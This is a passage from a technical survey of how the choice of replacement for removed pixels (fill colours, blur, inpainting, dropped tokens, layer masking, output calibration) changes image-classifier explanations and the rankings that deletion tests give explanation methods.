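Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, found considerably more agreement between replacements. They looked for minimal sufficient pixel sets, the smallest sets that preserve the classifier's decision, which are much like Carter and colleagues' sufficient input subsets. For 150 images from each of three datasets, they compared four fill values: the minimum, the maximum, the average and zero. Sets found with different fill values typically had a Dice score between 0.56 and 0.78, equivalent to a Jaccard similarity between 0.39 and 0.64. The Dice score $D$ is twice the number of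 shared pixels divided by the sum of the two set sizes, and converts to Jaccard similarity as $D/(2-D)$.

Their colours were less extreme than most of Jain and colleagues', and their search returns a set that works by construction, whereas LIME returns noisy coefficients. Either difference could explain the better agreement. Even so, the fill value could double the size of the explanation. For sets that preserve 90 per cent of the original confidence on ImageNet, the average share of the image was:

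| Network | Minimum | Maximum | Zero | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 20.3% | 21.8% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| RegNetY | 10.2% | 9.7% | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| EfficientNet-V2 | 18.3% | 18.5% | 17.4% | 17.4% |

ReX is a tool that ranks pixels by their causal responsibility for the decision. With its ranking, the choice of replacement hardly affects the size of the explanation for EfficientNet-V2, but the explanation for the ResNet can cover a ninth of the image or more than a fifth, depending on the replacement. The ranking that guides the search also matters. When Chanchal and colleagues used LIME's ranking instead, the sizes for EfficientNet-V2 ranged from 18.4 to 31.3 per cent.

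### Integrated gradients: the baseline or the path?

In integrated gradients, the photograph fades in from a baseline image, which serves as the replacement. Two studies from 2026 each introduce a variant of the method and compare variants on several networks.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, scored attributions with DiffID, the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher is better. The table gives their results on ImageNet for ordinary integrated gradients, which starts from black, for blur integrated gradients, which starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it, and for their own method:

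| Network | Black start, ordinary path | Blurred start, sharpening path | Black start, coarse-to-fine path |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.159 | 0.312 | 0.342 |
| VGG16 | 0.240 | 0.326 | 0.374 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.192 | 0.347 | 0.378 |

On ResNet18, starting from a blurred image nearly doubles the score, but blur integrated gradients changes both the starting image and the path from there to the photograph. Kim and colleagues' method keeps the black baseline and changes only the path, adding the largest components of the picture before the fine detail, and its score is even higher. The advantage of the blurred start could therefore come entirely from the path. Isolating the baseline's effect would require comparing different baselines with the same kind of path.

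The gain also depends on the data. On photographs of flowers, blur raised the score from 0.177 to 0.263 for ResNet18 but lowered it slightly for VGG16, from 0.318 to 0.312. It made almost no difference for InceptionV3 (0.255 and 0.256).

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, ran the ordinary and the blur method on six ImageNet networks. Their insertion score is the area under the insertion curve alone:

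| Network | Ordinary | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.395 | 0.310 |
| EfficientNet | 0.359 | 0.372 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.169 | 0.179 |
| ViT-Base | 0.535 | 0.569 |
| EVA-02 | 0.561 | 0.537 |
| DeiT3 | 0.644 | 0.528 |

Blur helps on three networks and hurts on three others. It lowers the insertion score on ResNet101 by about a fifth, while Kim and colleagues' insertion score for ResNet18 rose from 0.256 to 0.350. The networks differ in depth and probably in training. Myana and colleagues also specify a black baseline for all their path methods, so it is unclear where the blur path begins.

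The tests also replace pixels, and their choice of replacement could produce such differences too, since a ranking that scores well when removed pixels are blacked out may score poorly when they are blurred. Myana and colleagues also report a score that tracks accuracy as pixels are restored to a blurred photograph. On this score, the blur method did better on the same three networks and the ordinary method did better on the other three, although a test that starts from blur might be expected to favour the blur method. This makes it less likely that the differences come from a quirk of one test, and it suggests that no variant is best for every network.

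### Leaving patches out of a vision transformer

One response to missingness bias is to choose a better replacement colour, and another is to change how the classifier processes the image so that it doesn't need one.

It is fairly easy to make a vision transformer ignore removed pixels. ViT-S turns each of an image's 196 patches into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The layers that follow accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues remove a patch by deleting its token before the first of these layers. The remaining tokens keep their original position codes. The output then depends only on the kept pixels, as Covert and colleagues require.

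In an attention layer, each token receives a weighted average of the contents of all tokens, $o = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where the weights $a_i$ add up to 1. Without token $d$, the other weights grow to fill the gap, and the average becomes

$$o' = \frac{1}{1-a_d}\sum_{i \neq d} a_i v_i .$$

The layer would give exactly the same result if the token stayed, kept its weight $a_d$ and had $o'$ as its content, because $(1-a_d)\,o' + a_d\,o' = o'$. Within a layer, dropping a patch is therefore equivalent to filling it with a weighted average of the kept patches. The network still uses a replacement, but it computes a different one internally for each receiving token and layer.

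Dropping tokens largely removed the bias that Jain and colleagues had measured in the ResNet. The transformer's predictions stayed spread across the classes, and different explanations now scored differently on the deletion test. The transformer's own LIME explanation did best, followed by the one from a transformer trained from a different random start. Deleting the regions picked by the ResNet's explanation or by the random one changed few predictions.

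This ordering is better evidence than the agreement between colours, which was perfect for the transformer only because dropping a token involves no colour. A method that always returned the same heat map would be just as consistent. The test removes patches the same way as the explanation, which may help LIME, but that can't explain why the network's own explanation did better than the one from its twin.

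Token dropping accounts for only part of the improvement. When Jain and colleagues painted patches black for the transformer too, it was still far less biased than the ResNet, though more biased than with dropped tokens. But black patches can still affect transformers, including Sridhar and colleagues' brain-scan classifier, which shifted towards "healthy".

Removing tokens has two practical limits. It works only on whole patches, so to remove a superpixel, Jain and colleagues had to drop every patch it touched. The position codes also still reveal which patches are missing, so the model could in principle identify a removed dog from the shape of the hole.

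Models with built-in support for missing values can also be biased by them. XGBoost, a program that classifies tabular data with decision trees, accepts blank entries without replacement values. Sridhar and colleagues found that using this feature increased missingness bias on two medical datasets.

### Masking inside a convolutional network

A convolutional network can't simply skip part of the image, because its filters need a value at every position. In 2023, Balasubramanian and Feizi, in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed a substitute called layer masking. It carries the mask along through the network and erases the hidden area again at every layer:

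1. Set the hidden values to zero.
2. Fill a narrow strip inside the hole, starting at its edge, with the average of the neighbouring visible values. The strip is as wide as the layer's filter.
3. Apply the filter.
4. Update the mask. A position in the new layer counts as visible if at least one of the positions that feed into it was visible.

The strip avoids a sudden drop to zero, which would look like an edge and make the filters respond strongly. Near the end, where the network normally averages over all positions, layer masking averages over only the visible ones, which is again equivalent to filling the hole with their average.

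Step 4 makes the hole shrink. With 3×3 filters, the hole loses one position on each side per layer, so a 16×16 hole would close after eight such layers. ResNets contain shortcuts that add a layer's input to a later output. At these points, layer masking treats a position as visible only if it is visible in both, which opens the hole again.

Balasubramanian and Feizi removed patches from ImageNet photographs and recorded the accuracy of a ResNet-50 as the removed share grew from nothing to the whole image. The area under this curve is the average accuracy:

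| Replacement | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

When removed patches were replaced with black or grey, removing random patches did more damage than removing the most salient ones first. The loss of content can't explain this. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that salient patches tend to form one connected area, while randomly chosen patches are scattered and look like a maze. With layer masking, removing the most salient patches first did the most damage, as expected.

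They also ran LIME with each replacement on 512 images, painted the 20 highest-ranked patches grey, and measured the remaining accuracy, where lower is better. It was 0.701 for LIME with black, 0.609 with grey and 0.334 with layer masking. Layer masking won by a wide margin, even though painting the patches grey should have favoured the explanations made with grey. This deletion test separated explanations that differed in how LIME had hidden the patches, whereas Jain and colleagues found a four-way tie, also on a ResNet-50. The difference may be due to the fill, since Jain and colleagues painted the patches black, or to differences in how the two networks were trained.

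The result also helps answer the concern that a network with layer masking is no longer the network being explained. The explanations were computed with layer masking, but they still predicted which patches would reduce accuracy when the test hid them in the ordinary way, by replacing them with grey.

The shape of a mask can also affect the prediction, since a black area with the outline of sunglasses may itself look like sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi masked objects along their outlines, then cut each mask into four pieces and moved the pieces to opposite corners, which kept the masked area the same but removed the object's shape. Of the methods compared, layer masking gave the lowest average accuracy with the object-shaped mask and the highest with the scrambled one, which suggests that it revealed the least about the shape. With black masks, the network also misclassified prairie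 grouse as black grouse.

Replacement values matter inside the network as well as in the image, and layer masking works largely because it uses good ones. Averaged over several ways of dividing the image and orders of removal, accuracy was 0.440 with grey and 0.560 with layer masking. When Balasubramanian and Feizi used zeros instead of the strip of neighbouring averages, accuracy fell to 0.450, barely better than grey.

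### Activation-Deactivation

Chanchal and colleagues' framework, Activation-Deactivation, is similar but doesn't use the strip. Their version for convolutional networks, ConvAD, runs each layer and then zeroes the internal values that come from the hidden area. It keeps a position if the share of its inputs that are visible exceeds a threshold $\tau$. All their experiments use $\tau = 0$, which switches off only the positions whose inputs are entirely hidden.

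They prove that the modified network gives exactly the original output when nothing is hidden, and they criticise layer masking for lacking this guarantee. They also acknowledge that leakage occurs where a filter straddles the edge of a hidden region, because its output there mixes visible and hidden positions. Scattered hidden regions create such edges throughout the image.

Each sufficient pixel set was pasted onto 100 plain backgrounds to measure how often the network still gave the original class. Sets found with ConvAD did 30 to 40 per cent better on average than those from other methods. On backgrounds taken from other photographs, sets that preserve 90 per cent of the network's confidence kept the original class only about 20 per cent of the time.

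However, the ConvAD sets were also larger. For ResNet-50 they covered 23.8 per cent of the image, against 11.0 to 21.8 per cent for the four fill values. For EfficientNet-V2 they covered 26.7 per cent, against at most 18.5 per cent for the fill values. A larger piece of the photograph would tend to survive better on any background. Chanchal and colleagues make the same point about a variant of layer masking whose huge explanations transferred well between networks. Comparing sets of equal size would show how much of ConvAD's advantage remains.

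Removing the fill colour did not lead to a single agreed explanation either. The ConvAD sets had a Dice overlap of at most 0.47 with those found by ordinary masking, and the layer-masking sets had at most 0.27, while sets found with different fill values overlapped with one another by at least 0.56. Chanchal and colleagues take the low overlap as a sign that ConvAD finds different evidence. It could also mean that zeros deep inside the network have their own effects, because an internal value of zero often indicates that a pattern is absent from the hidden area.

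### Training on masked images

If a network handles masked images poorly because it wasn't trained on any, one can train it on them. Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out at random. Removing patches then changed the network's predictions much less. The deletion test could now distinguish between the LIME explanations, and those generated for the network itself scored best. Retraining the transformer with dropped tokens changed its behaviour very little.

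The usual objection to retraining is that it produces a different network from the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues, who proposed retraining as a way to score explanations, listed this drawback themselves. The hospital scans with a printed label show why it is serious. Suppose the label is on every scan with cancer, and the original classifier uses nothing else. During retraining, the label is hidden half of the time, so the new classifier has to learn to recognise tumours as well. On complete scans the two classifiers give the same answers. But an explanation of the new one highlights the tumour, and the hospital wrongly concludes that the original classifier doesn't depend on the label alone.

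Jain and colleagues measured a large gap between the original and the retrained ResNet, a sign that the two process masked images differently. They found almost no gap for the transformer, which is reassuring, but two networks can change their predictions equally often for different reasons.

The objection does not apply if the hospital uses a classifier trained on masked images from the start, because the network it explains is the one it relies on. Some standard training recipes already cover parts of each image with grey. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 trained this way handled grey areas well, but the outline of the mask still influenced its predictions for classes such as sunglasses and megaliths. Training on random squares does not prepare a network for every shape of hole, and training on object-shaped holes might teach it to predict the class from the shape of the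 hole.

### MCal: correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues leave the network as it is and correct its outputs. Their method, MCal, rests on a simple measure of missingness bias. Let $p_c$ be the share of complete images that the network assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ the share after random masking. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two,

$$\sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c},$$

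which is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they move apart.

The measure has an important weakness, because some shifts are justified. Take 200 brain scans, half of them with a tumour, and a classifier that says "tumour" exactly when one is visible. Suppose random masks hide the tumour in 50 of the 100 tumour scans. The classifier now says "tumour" for 50 scans instead of 100, and the measure gives

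$$0.25 \ln \frac{0.25}{0.5} + 0.75 \ln \frac{0.75}{0.5} \approx 0.13 .$$

The only tumours this classifier fails to report are ones nobody could see, so it has no bias towards "healthy". The measure can also miss errors that cancel out. If masking turned every "tumour" prediction into "healthy" and vice versa, the shares would stay at one half each and the measure would be zero.

For the correction, let $z$ be the list of logits that the network produces for a masked image, one for each class. MCal replaces it with

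$$\tilde z = Wz + b,$$

where the matrix $W$ rescales and mixes the logits and the vector $b$ shifts them. With the four classes of the brain-scan dataset, this takes 16 numbers for $W$ and 4 for $b$. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet it would take about a million, and Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting and suggest a simpler $W$ in such cases. The training problem is convex, meaning that any solution that small adjustments can't improve is the best one overall, and training took no more than five seconds in the runs they timed. Because the bias grows with the masked share, they recommend a separate correction for each of several shares.

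They tested MCal on brain scans, chest X-rays and breast tissue, on medical exam questions answered by a language model, and on tables of patient data. They compared it mainly with fine-tuning the whole network on masked inputs. Fine-tuning did best on the brain scans, where it reduced the measure to 0.00067, but MCal often matched or beat it elsewhere. The comparison slightly favours MCal, because it used a separate correction for each share of the input that was masked, while a single fine-tuned network handled all the shares. With only one correction, MCal usually did worse than fine-tuning.

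### The original answer as the target

MCal learns $W$ and $b$ from pairs of a complete image and its masked version. The target for the masked version is the class that the network predicted for the complete image, regardless of what the mask hides. For example, if the network predicted "tumour" for the complete image, the target is still "tumour" when the mask covers only the tumour.

In the example with 200 scans, the classifier gives only two kinds of output on masked scans. It labels 50 scans "tumour", and all of them have the target "tumour". It labels the other 150 "healthy", but 50 of these also have the target "tumour". The best correction raises the probability of a tumour in this second group from 0 to $50/150 \approx 0.33$. Hiding the tumour then lowers the score from 1 to 0.33 instead of to 0, so the correction removes a third of the real effect even though there was no bias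 to correct.

In general, the ideal correction returns the probability of each original prediction given the logits for the masked image. This resembles conditional sampling, except that it conditions on the logits instead of the kept pixels, and it carries a similar risk. If swelling elsewhere in the brain affects the logits in a way that usually accompanies a tumour, the correction can restore the prediction "tumour" even when the tumour is hidden, making the tumour appear unimportant.

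The training target also weakens one of the main results. Sridhar and colleagues report that LIME and SHAP explanations of brain scans improved on sufficiency, which measures the drop in confidence when only the top-ranked patches remain visible. But MCal trains the outputs to preserve the original prediction on masked images, so the drop should shrink for any ranking, even a random one. Scoring random rankings with and without the correction would show whether the explanations had improved. They also found that LIME gave less weight to the borders of the scans, where tumours are rare. This is more encouraging, but it rests on selected examples.

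MCal is less exposed than retraining to the charge of explaining a different model. Suppose one computes attributions from logits and uses a single correction throughout. Occlusion, Shapley values and the version of LIME that Jain and colleagues used all depend linearly on the score. If $\phi_i^{k}$ is the attribution of region $i$ for class $k$ before the correction, the corrected attribution for class $c$ is

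$$\tilde\phi_i^{\,c} = \sum_k W_{ck}\,\phi_i^{k}.$$

The shift $b$ drops out, because adding a constant to every score does not change the differences between them. The corrected heat map is a blend of the original network's heat maps for its classes. A region that affects none of the network's logits is therefore given no importance, so in the hospital example MCal could not make a classifier that relies only on the label appear to use the tumour.

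The same formula limits what a single correction can achieve. Shifting the logits towards "healthy" by the same amount on all masked scans can produce a large KL value, but it doesn't change the weights LIME gives to patches, because LIME's constant term absorbs the shift. Shifts that vary with the pattern of the mask do distort those weights, and a correction that receives only the logits can't be matched to the pattern. Separate corrections for different masked shares can account for the amount hidden, but then the shifts no longer cancel. Hiding one more patch may switch to a different correction and change the score, whatever the patch contained.

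## Does the replacement change which explanation method scores best?

A deletion test also has to fill the regions it removes, so its results depend partly on the fill. The fill can change how explanation methods rank if it lowers the classifier's score more for some methods than for others. This can happen because methods select pixels in different patterns. One may select a compact area around a dog's head while another selects specks all over the photograph, and a classifier can react very differently to one grey area than to a thousand grey specks.

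*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared established methods with a random ranking of pixels, filling the removed pixels with zeros in one test and random noise in another. It concludes that the score falls both because the removed pixels are isolated and because information is lost, so a steep curve could reflect either effect or both.

*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) examines a network that detects floods in radar images. When the experimenters filled patches with the lowest value of each channel, the heat maps highlighted mainly the background. Calm water is dark in radar images, so this filling probably resembles the water it is supposed to hide. Removing the regions these maps ranked highest left the network's Dice score close to 0.8 at first, which suggests that the maps missed what the network relied on.

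### Two orders of removal

The usual deletion test removes the most influential regions first, and the score falls quickly if the explanation is good. The test can also remove the least influential regions first, in which case the score stays high for as long as possible if the explanation is good. This second version produces the same images as the insertion test in reverse order, so the area under the curve is the same.

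Let $p_k(\pi)$ be the probability of the original class after the test has filled the first $k$ of $n$ regions in the order $\pi$. The area under the curve is essentially the average

$$A(\pi) = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} p_k(\pi).$$

$M$ is this average when the most influential regions are removed first, and $L$ is the average when the least influential are removed first. A good explanation has a small $M$ and a large $L$. The first version of the 2024 paper by Blücher and colleagues swaps these labels in one equation, but its later formulas and its diagram of the curves match the definitions here.

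The two removal orders can disagree about an explanation even with a perfect replacement. Suppose the classifier needs to see either of a dog's ears, and an explanation ranks the left ear first and the right ear last. Removing the most influential regions first leaves the right ear until the end, so the classifier's score hardly falls and the explanation looks terrible. Removing the least influential regions first leaves the left ear until the end, so the score again hardly falls, but in this order that makes the explanation look excellent. Blücher and colleagues cite a proof by Hama and colleagues that the two orders share the same best ranking if every region adds a fixed amount to the score. That condition fails here because each ear counts only when the other is missing.

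### Integrated gradients in first and last place

Blücher and colleagues compared five replacements: the dataset's mean colour, a patch from a random training image, a single colour taken from the photograph itself, Telea's classical inpainting, and inpainting with a diffusion model. They studied two ResNet-50s and a vision transformer, but ranked explanation methods only on the ResNets. For the ranking, they divided each photograph into 25, 100, 500 or 5,000 superpixels. This gave 40 setups across the replacements and the two networks, which they ran on 100 random ImageNet photographs.

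Three of the methods show how much can change: integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and saliency, which uses the size of the gradient at each pixel.

| Rank | Donors, most influential first | Donors, least influential first | Diffusion, most influential first | Diffusion, least influential first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated gradients |
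| 2 | LRP | Saliency | Saliency | LRP |
| 3 | Saliency | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | Saliency |

The replacement determines whether integrated gradients scores best or worst of the three methods. In the usual deletion test, it comes first with patches from training images and last with diffusion inpainting. With the order of removal reversed, it comes last with patches and first with inpainting. LRP beats saliency in all four cases.

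An older experiment by Samek and colleagues offers a possible reason why integrated gradients is so unstable. They ran the deletion test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, filling the removed pixels with a simple inpainter. With integrated gradients, the score fell fastest at first and then levelled off. They remark that occlusion and LRP, unlike integrated gradients, do not run into adversarial examples, which are inputs where small changes fool the network without removing what it recognises. Whether the fast early drop outweighs the later levelling off depends on how much the filling itself lowers the score.

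Across the 40 setups, all six methods and a random ranking placed in 17 different orders when the most influential regions were removed first, and in 23 when the least influential were. Blücher and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to promote a particular method could pick a setup that makes it look good.

### How much survives random removal

To sort the setups, Blücher and colleagues use the reliability score on which diffusion inpainting did best. It involves no explanation, only the original class's probability averaged over the steps of random removals:

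$$R = \mathbb{E}_{\text{random } \pi}\big[A(\pi)\big].$$

The R-OMS ("reference out-of-model-scope") score, $R$, is high when the network still recognises the photograph from what remains and low when the filling prevents this. Patches from training images scored low, even though they are pieces of real photographs, because their content adds new evidence that competes with the original.

For each design choice, they measured how far $R$ moved between the extremes of that choice and summarised the results over several experiments:

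| Design choice | Variation in $R$ |
|---|---|
| Replacement | 0.188 |
| Number of superpixels | 0.074 |
| Model | 0.055 |
| Shape of the superpixels | 0.037 |

The replacement affects the reliability score about two and a half times as much as the number of superpixels does, and five times as much as their shape does. But when Blücher and colleagues tested which choices predict how closely a ranking of explanation methods matches the most common ranking, the number of superpixels did at least as well as the replacement. Both had a correlation of 0.57 when the most influential regions were removed first. In the opposite order, the correlation was 0.53 for the number of superpixels and 0.41 for the replacement.

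The choice of replacement also interacts with superpixel size. The mean colour, the donor patches and the single colour from the photograph were more reliable with a few large superpixels, while both kinds of inpainting were more reliable with many small ones. Small holes are easier to fill convincingly, and also easier to fill with almost exactly what was there.

Two networks of identical design can react differently to the same mean colour if they were trained differently. One of the ResNet-50s was trained with the standard recipe, which uses crops and mirror images of intact photographs. The other was trained with a newer recipe by Wightman and colleagues, which also blends photographs and pastes rectangles from one into another. Because the second network was trained to recognise dogs partly covered by pasted rectangles, a flat patch in the middle of a dog should affect its prediction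 less than the first network's. The reliability score therefore depends on both the replacement and the network, so a table of "good" replacements measured on one ResNet-50 may not hold for another.

On the vision transformer, filling patches by diffusion inpainting gave nearly the same $R$ as leaving them out, and the network's internal activations were also similar. Blücher and colleagues call this unexpected and count it in favour of diffusion. It is less surprising if leaving out a patch amounts to filling it with a weighted average of the kept patches, since both techniques then use the kept patches to fill the gap.

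### Subtracting one order from the other

$R$ also limits how much a ranking can improve on random removal in each order. If random removal gives an average probability of 0.10, removing the most influential regions first can lower that average by at most 0.10, while removing them last can raise it by up to 0.90. A higher $R$ leaves more room for improvement in the first order and less in the second. Blücher and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. The differences between explanation methods grew with $R$ when the most influential regions were removed first (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank with it in the opposite order (−0.92).

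They therefore combine the two orders in a measure called symmetric relevance gain:

$$\text{SRG} = (L - R) + (R - M) = L - M.$$

The random reference $R$ drops out. Here is an invented example for a single explanation method:

| Replacement | $R$ | $M$ | $L$ | $R - M$ | $L - R$ | SRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Diffusion | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

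Each one-sided gain changes a lot with the replacement, but their sum stays the same. The real results come close to this. Across the 40 setups, the variance of LRP's result was 0.0110 for $R - M$, 0.0128 for $L - R$ and only 0.0005 for their sum, SRG. These variances imply a correlation of about −0.98 between the two gains, so in setups where LRP's gain was lower in one order, it was higher in the other by almost the same amount.

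SRG is the average difference between the scores of two complementary images. In one, the $n-k$ least influential regions have been replaced, so only the top $k$ are visible. In the other, the top $k$ have been replaced and everything else is visible. Both images have the same borders between filling and photograph, so any effect of the borders alone cancels. An effect that depends only on how much of the image is filling also cancels when all the steps are added up. Effects that depend on the content remain, for instance when a donor patch happens to show another dog.

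The agreement between the rankings must come from adding the two gains, not from the disappearance of $R$. Within one setup, $R$ is the same for every explanation method, so subtracting it cannot change their order. Removing the least influential regions first tends to separate the methods more with donors, while removing the most influential first tends to do so with diffusion. In the table of rankings, the columns for these two cases are identical, with LRP first and integrated gradients last, and the sum follows their order.

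With SRG, the 40 setups gave 7 different rankings instead of 17 or 23, and these differed only by swaps between neighbouring methods or among low-ranked ones. In a final comparison with 25 superpixels and classical inpainting, Shapley values scored 0.47, LRP 0.35, saliency 0.25 and integrated gradients 0.23. A random ranking would score zero.

### What consistent rankings prove

Consistency across the 40 setups shows that these particular replacements no longer decide the ranking. This matters because a ranking that changes with the fill colour depends on more than the explanation methods. Consistency doesn't show that the ranking is correct, though, since sorting the methods alphabetically would also give the same ranking in every setup. All 40 setups use the same photographs and two networks with the same layers, and all assume that the probability of one class as pixels are removed is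 the right thing to measure. If these shared choices cause the same error in every setup, agreement between the setups won't reveal it.

In the published version of their paper, in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Blücher and colleagues maintain that SRG resolves the disagreement, citing their 40 setups as evidence. Picard and colleagues tried to repeat the result with 10 replacements and 12 explanation methods, using 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50V2, and found SRG as unstable as the one-sided tests. They suspect that Blücher and colleagues had not included replacements that remove enough information. That may be right, but the studies also differ in other ways, including the number of methods. A ranking of twelve methods can change in far more ways than a ranking of six, particularly if several have nearly equal scores. Either way, the stability that Blücher and colleagues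 found does not carry over to every set of replacements, so a benchmark that reports SRG with a single replacement still needs a check with another.

Blücher and colleagues also measured how much an explanation benefits when the test uses the same replacement. They computed Shapley values with four replacements and tested each version with all four. The matching version scored best in three of the tests and came within 0.0015 of the best score in the fourth, while the worst mismatch worsened the score by 0.072. This effect is noticeable but smaller than the gaps between many methods. In the final comparison, Shapley values computed with the mean colour still scored 0.40, ahead of LRP.

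The advantage was larger in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021), which introduces a modified version of RISE and a new variant of the deletion test. On a ResNet-50, the modification reduced the area under the deletion curve by 14 per cent in the standard test and by 25 per cent in the new one. On VGG16, the reductions were 7 and 16 per cent.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends comparing methods in such tests with a random removal order and with the best possible order, found by exhaustive search. These two references show where a method falls between worthless and perfect. But the search would use the same altered images, so with a harsh replacement the "perfect" order may just be the one that produces the most confusing pattern for the classifier.

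### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues avoid unfamiliar images in another way, by making them familiar. Their test from 2019 is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share, say 10 per cent, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
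4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, then repeat the procedure with larger shares.

Because the new network was trained on images filled with the mean colour, any fall in accuracy must come from the missing information rather than from unfamiliar filling.

The main objection to ROAR, as to other methods that retrain, is that it tests a different network from the one that produced the explanation. A correct explanation of the hospital classifier that uses only the printed label would score badly, because the new network stays accurate by recognising the tumours. ROAR measures whether a ranking finds everything in the data that could predict the class. That is reasonable for studying a dataset, but an explanation of a particular classifier is meant to show what that classifier uses.

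Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Comparing 12 explanation methods at five shares of removed pixels requires training 60 networks, and more if the runs are repeated to average out random variation in training.

After retraining, the new network can learn to predict the class from the shape of the removed region, a problem Rong and colleagues examined in 2022. If an explanation marks exactly the outline of the dog, removing those pixels leaves accuracy high, and an excellent explanation again looks poor. If one removes the least influential pixels instead, the dog-shaped border raises the explanation's score. The score therefore depends on the removal order for a reason unrelated to the original classifier.

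### Noisy linear imputation

Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), keeps the original network and tries to make the mask hard to see. Each removed pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$r_{i,j} = \tfrac16\big(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}\big) + \tfrac1{12}\big(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}\big).$$

The weights add up to 1. If a neighbour is missing too, its unknown value appears in the equation, so a hole of 500 pixels gives 500 equations per colour channel, which a computer solves together. The resulting values change smoothly across the hole, and a little random noise is then added to hide the smoothness that would reveal it. This takes far less computation than training a network or running a diffusion model.

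ROAD's weakness is that its filling may restore what the test meant to remove. If an isolated pixel is removed from a patch of snow, its neighbours have a brightness of about 0.80, and the formula fills it with about 0.80. When a heat map scatters its highest values over single pixels, removing them would therefore change the image very little, and the deletion curve would stay flat even if those pixels mattered. When a heat map marks a solid block, removing it erases the block's texture and detail. ROAD may therefore favour compact heat maps over scattered ones of equal merit. Blücher and colleagues found that classical inpainting kept the original class's probability higher with smaller superpixels, as one would expect if small holes are restored almost intact. Large holes have the opposite problem, because the filling is a smooth, slightly noisy gradient that would not usually appear in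 a photograph where, for example, a dog's head should be.

### A detector of AI-generated photographs

The most recent warning comes from *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026), which studied fake photographs in product reviews. For example, a customer may use an image generator to add damage to a product and claim a refund. The evidence that such a photograph is fake has no obvious location. The researchers trained detectors and asked whether a heat map could serve as evidence beside the verdict. They accept a map only if removing its highlighted regions lowers the detector's score by more than removing random regions does, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely above zero.

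In the main experiments they blurred the removed regions. For one early detector they repeated the test with the channel mean, a flat colour. The table gives the advantage over a random map for three methods of their own that work on superpixels or connected regions:

| Method | Blur | Channel mean |
|---|---|---|
| Hide one superpixel at a time | −0.76 (−2.59 to 0.42) | +2.36 (−0.15 to 6.56) |
| Find the smallest region that moves the score | −1.06 (−3.73 to 0.67) | +0.78 (−0.30 to 2.27) |
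| Combination of several maps | −0.84 (−2.93 to 0.57) | +1.80 (−0.46 to 5.42) |

All three methods look worse than random when the removed pixels are replaced with blur, but better than random when they are replaced with the mean colour. The blur figures come from 368 edited photographs and the mean-colour figures from 120 of them. The blur results were still worse than random on those 120, so the difference in samples does not explain the reversal.

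However, every interval in the table includes zero, so no method was distinguishable from a random map with either replacement. The averages also depend on a few images. With the mean colour, hiding one superpixel at a time had the largest average advantage over the random map, but it beat that map on only 53 of the 120 photographs. The experiment is good evidence that a published ranking could have been reversed, but it doesn't reliably show which method is better.

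Part of the problem was the detector. In a related run, it classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, which left little for any map to explain. With a better detector and blur as the replacement, 12 of 17 maps beat the random map on 200 edited photographs, and 8 of 17 did on 60 fully generated images. Kuturin and colleagues did not repeat the mean-colour test on that detector. They note that occlusion, one of the leading methods, uses blur to make its own maps, which gives it an advantage in the blur test.

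Diffusion inpainting, the most reliable replacement by Blücher and colleagues' score, could not be used here because it would add the same traces of artificial generation that the detector is built to find.

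## Which replacement gives a meaningful counterfactual?

No single replacement suits every classifier or every purpose. A drop in the score is meaningful only when it is used to answer a particular question, and the same drop can be used to answer several different questions.

### Changed values, missing information, absent objects

In a hypothetical example, a classifier gives a photograph of a dog and its shadow on a sunny lawn a score of 0.90 for "dog". An experimenter then hides the pixels that show the dog.

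The experimenter may want to know what the classifier outputs when certain pixel values are changed to specific others. Any replacement gives an exact answer, as long as the experimenter says which one was used. If painting the dog grey lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.25, the drop of 0.65 is the measured effect of that change. An engineer who worries about stickers or dead camera pixels needs this kind of answer and should pick a replacement that looks like the expected fault.

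An experimenter may want to know how the classifier would score the image without the information in a region. That requires averaging over what the region might have contained, or using a network that can leave patches out. Researchers disagree about whether the average should take the kept pixels into account. If it does, those pixels can reveal what was removed. Suppose the image scores 0.90 for "dog", and the dog is removed but its shadow on the grass is kept. An inpainter might paint a dog in 7 of 10 samples, which still score 0.90, and bare grass in the other 3, which score 0.10. The average is 0.66, so the score drops by only 0.24.

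The experimenter may also want to know what the classifier would output if the dog had never been there. The right input is a picture of the lawn without the dog or its shadow, ideally a second photograph taken after the dog has left. If that picture scores 0.02, the drop from the original 0.90 is 0.88. Object removal by inpainting comes closest to producing such a picture, provided the inpainter doesn't paint another dog.

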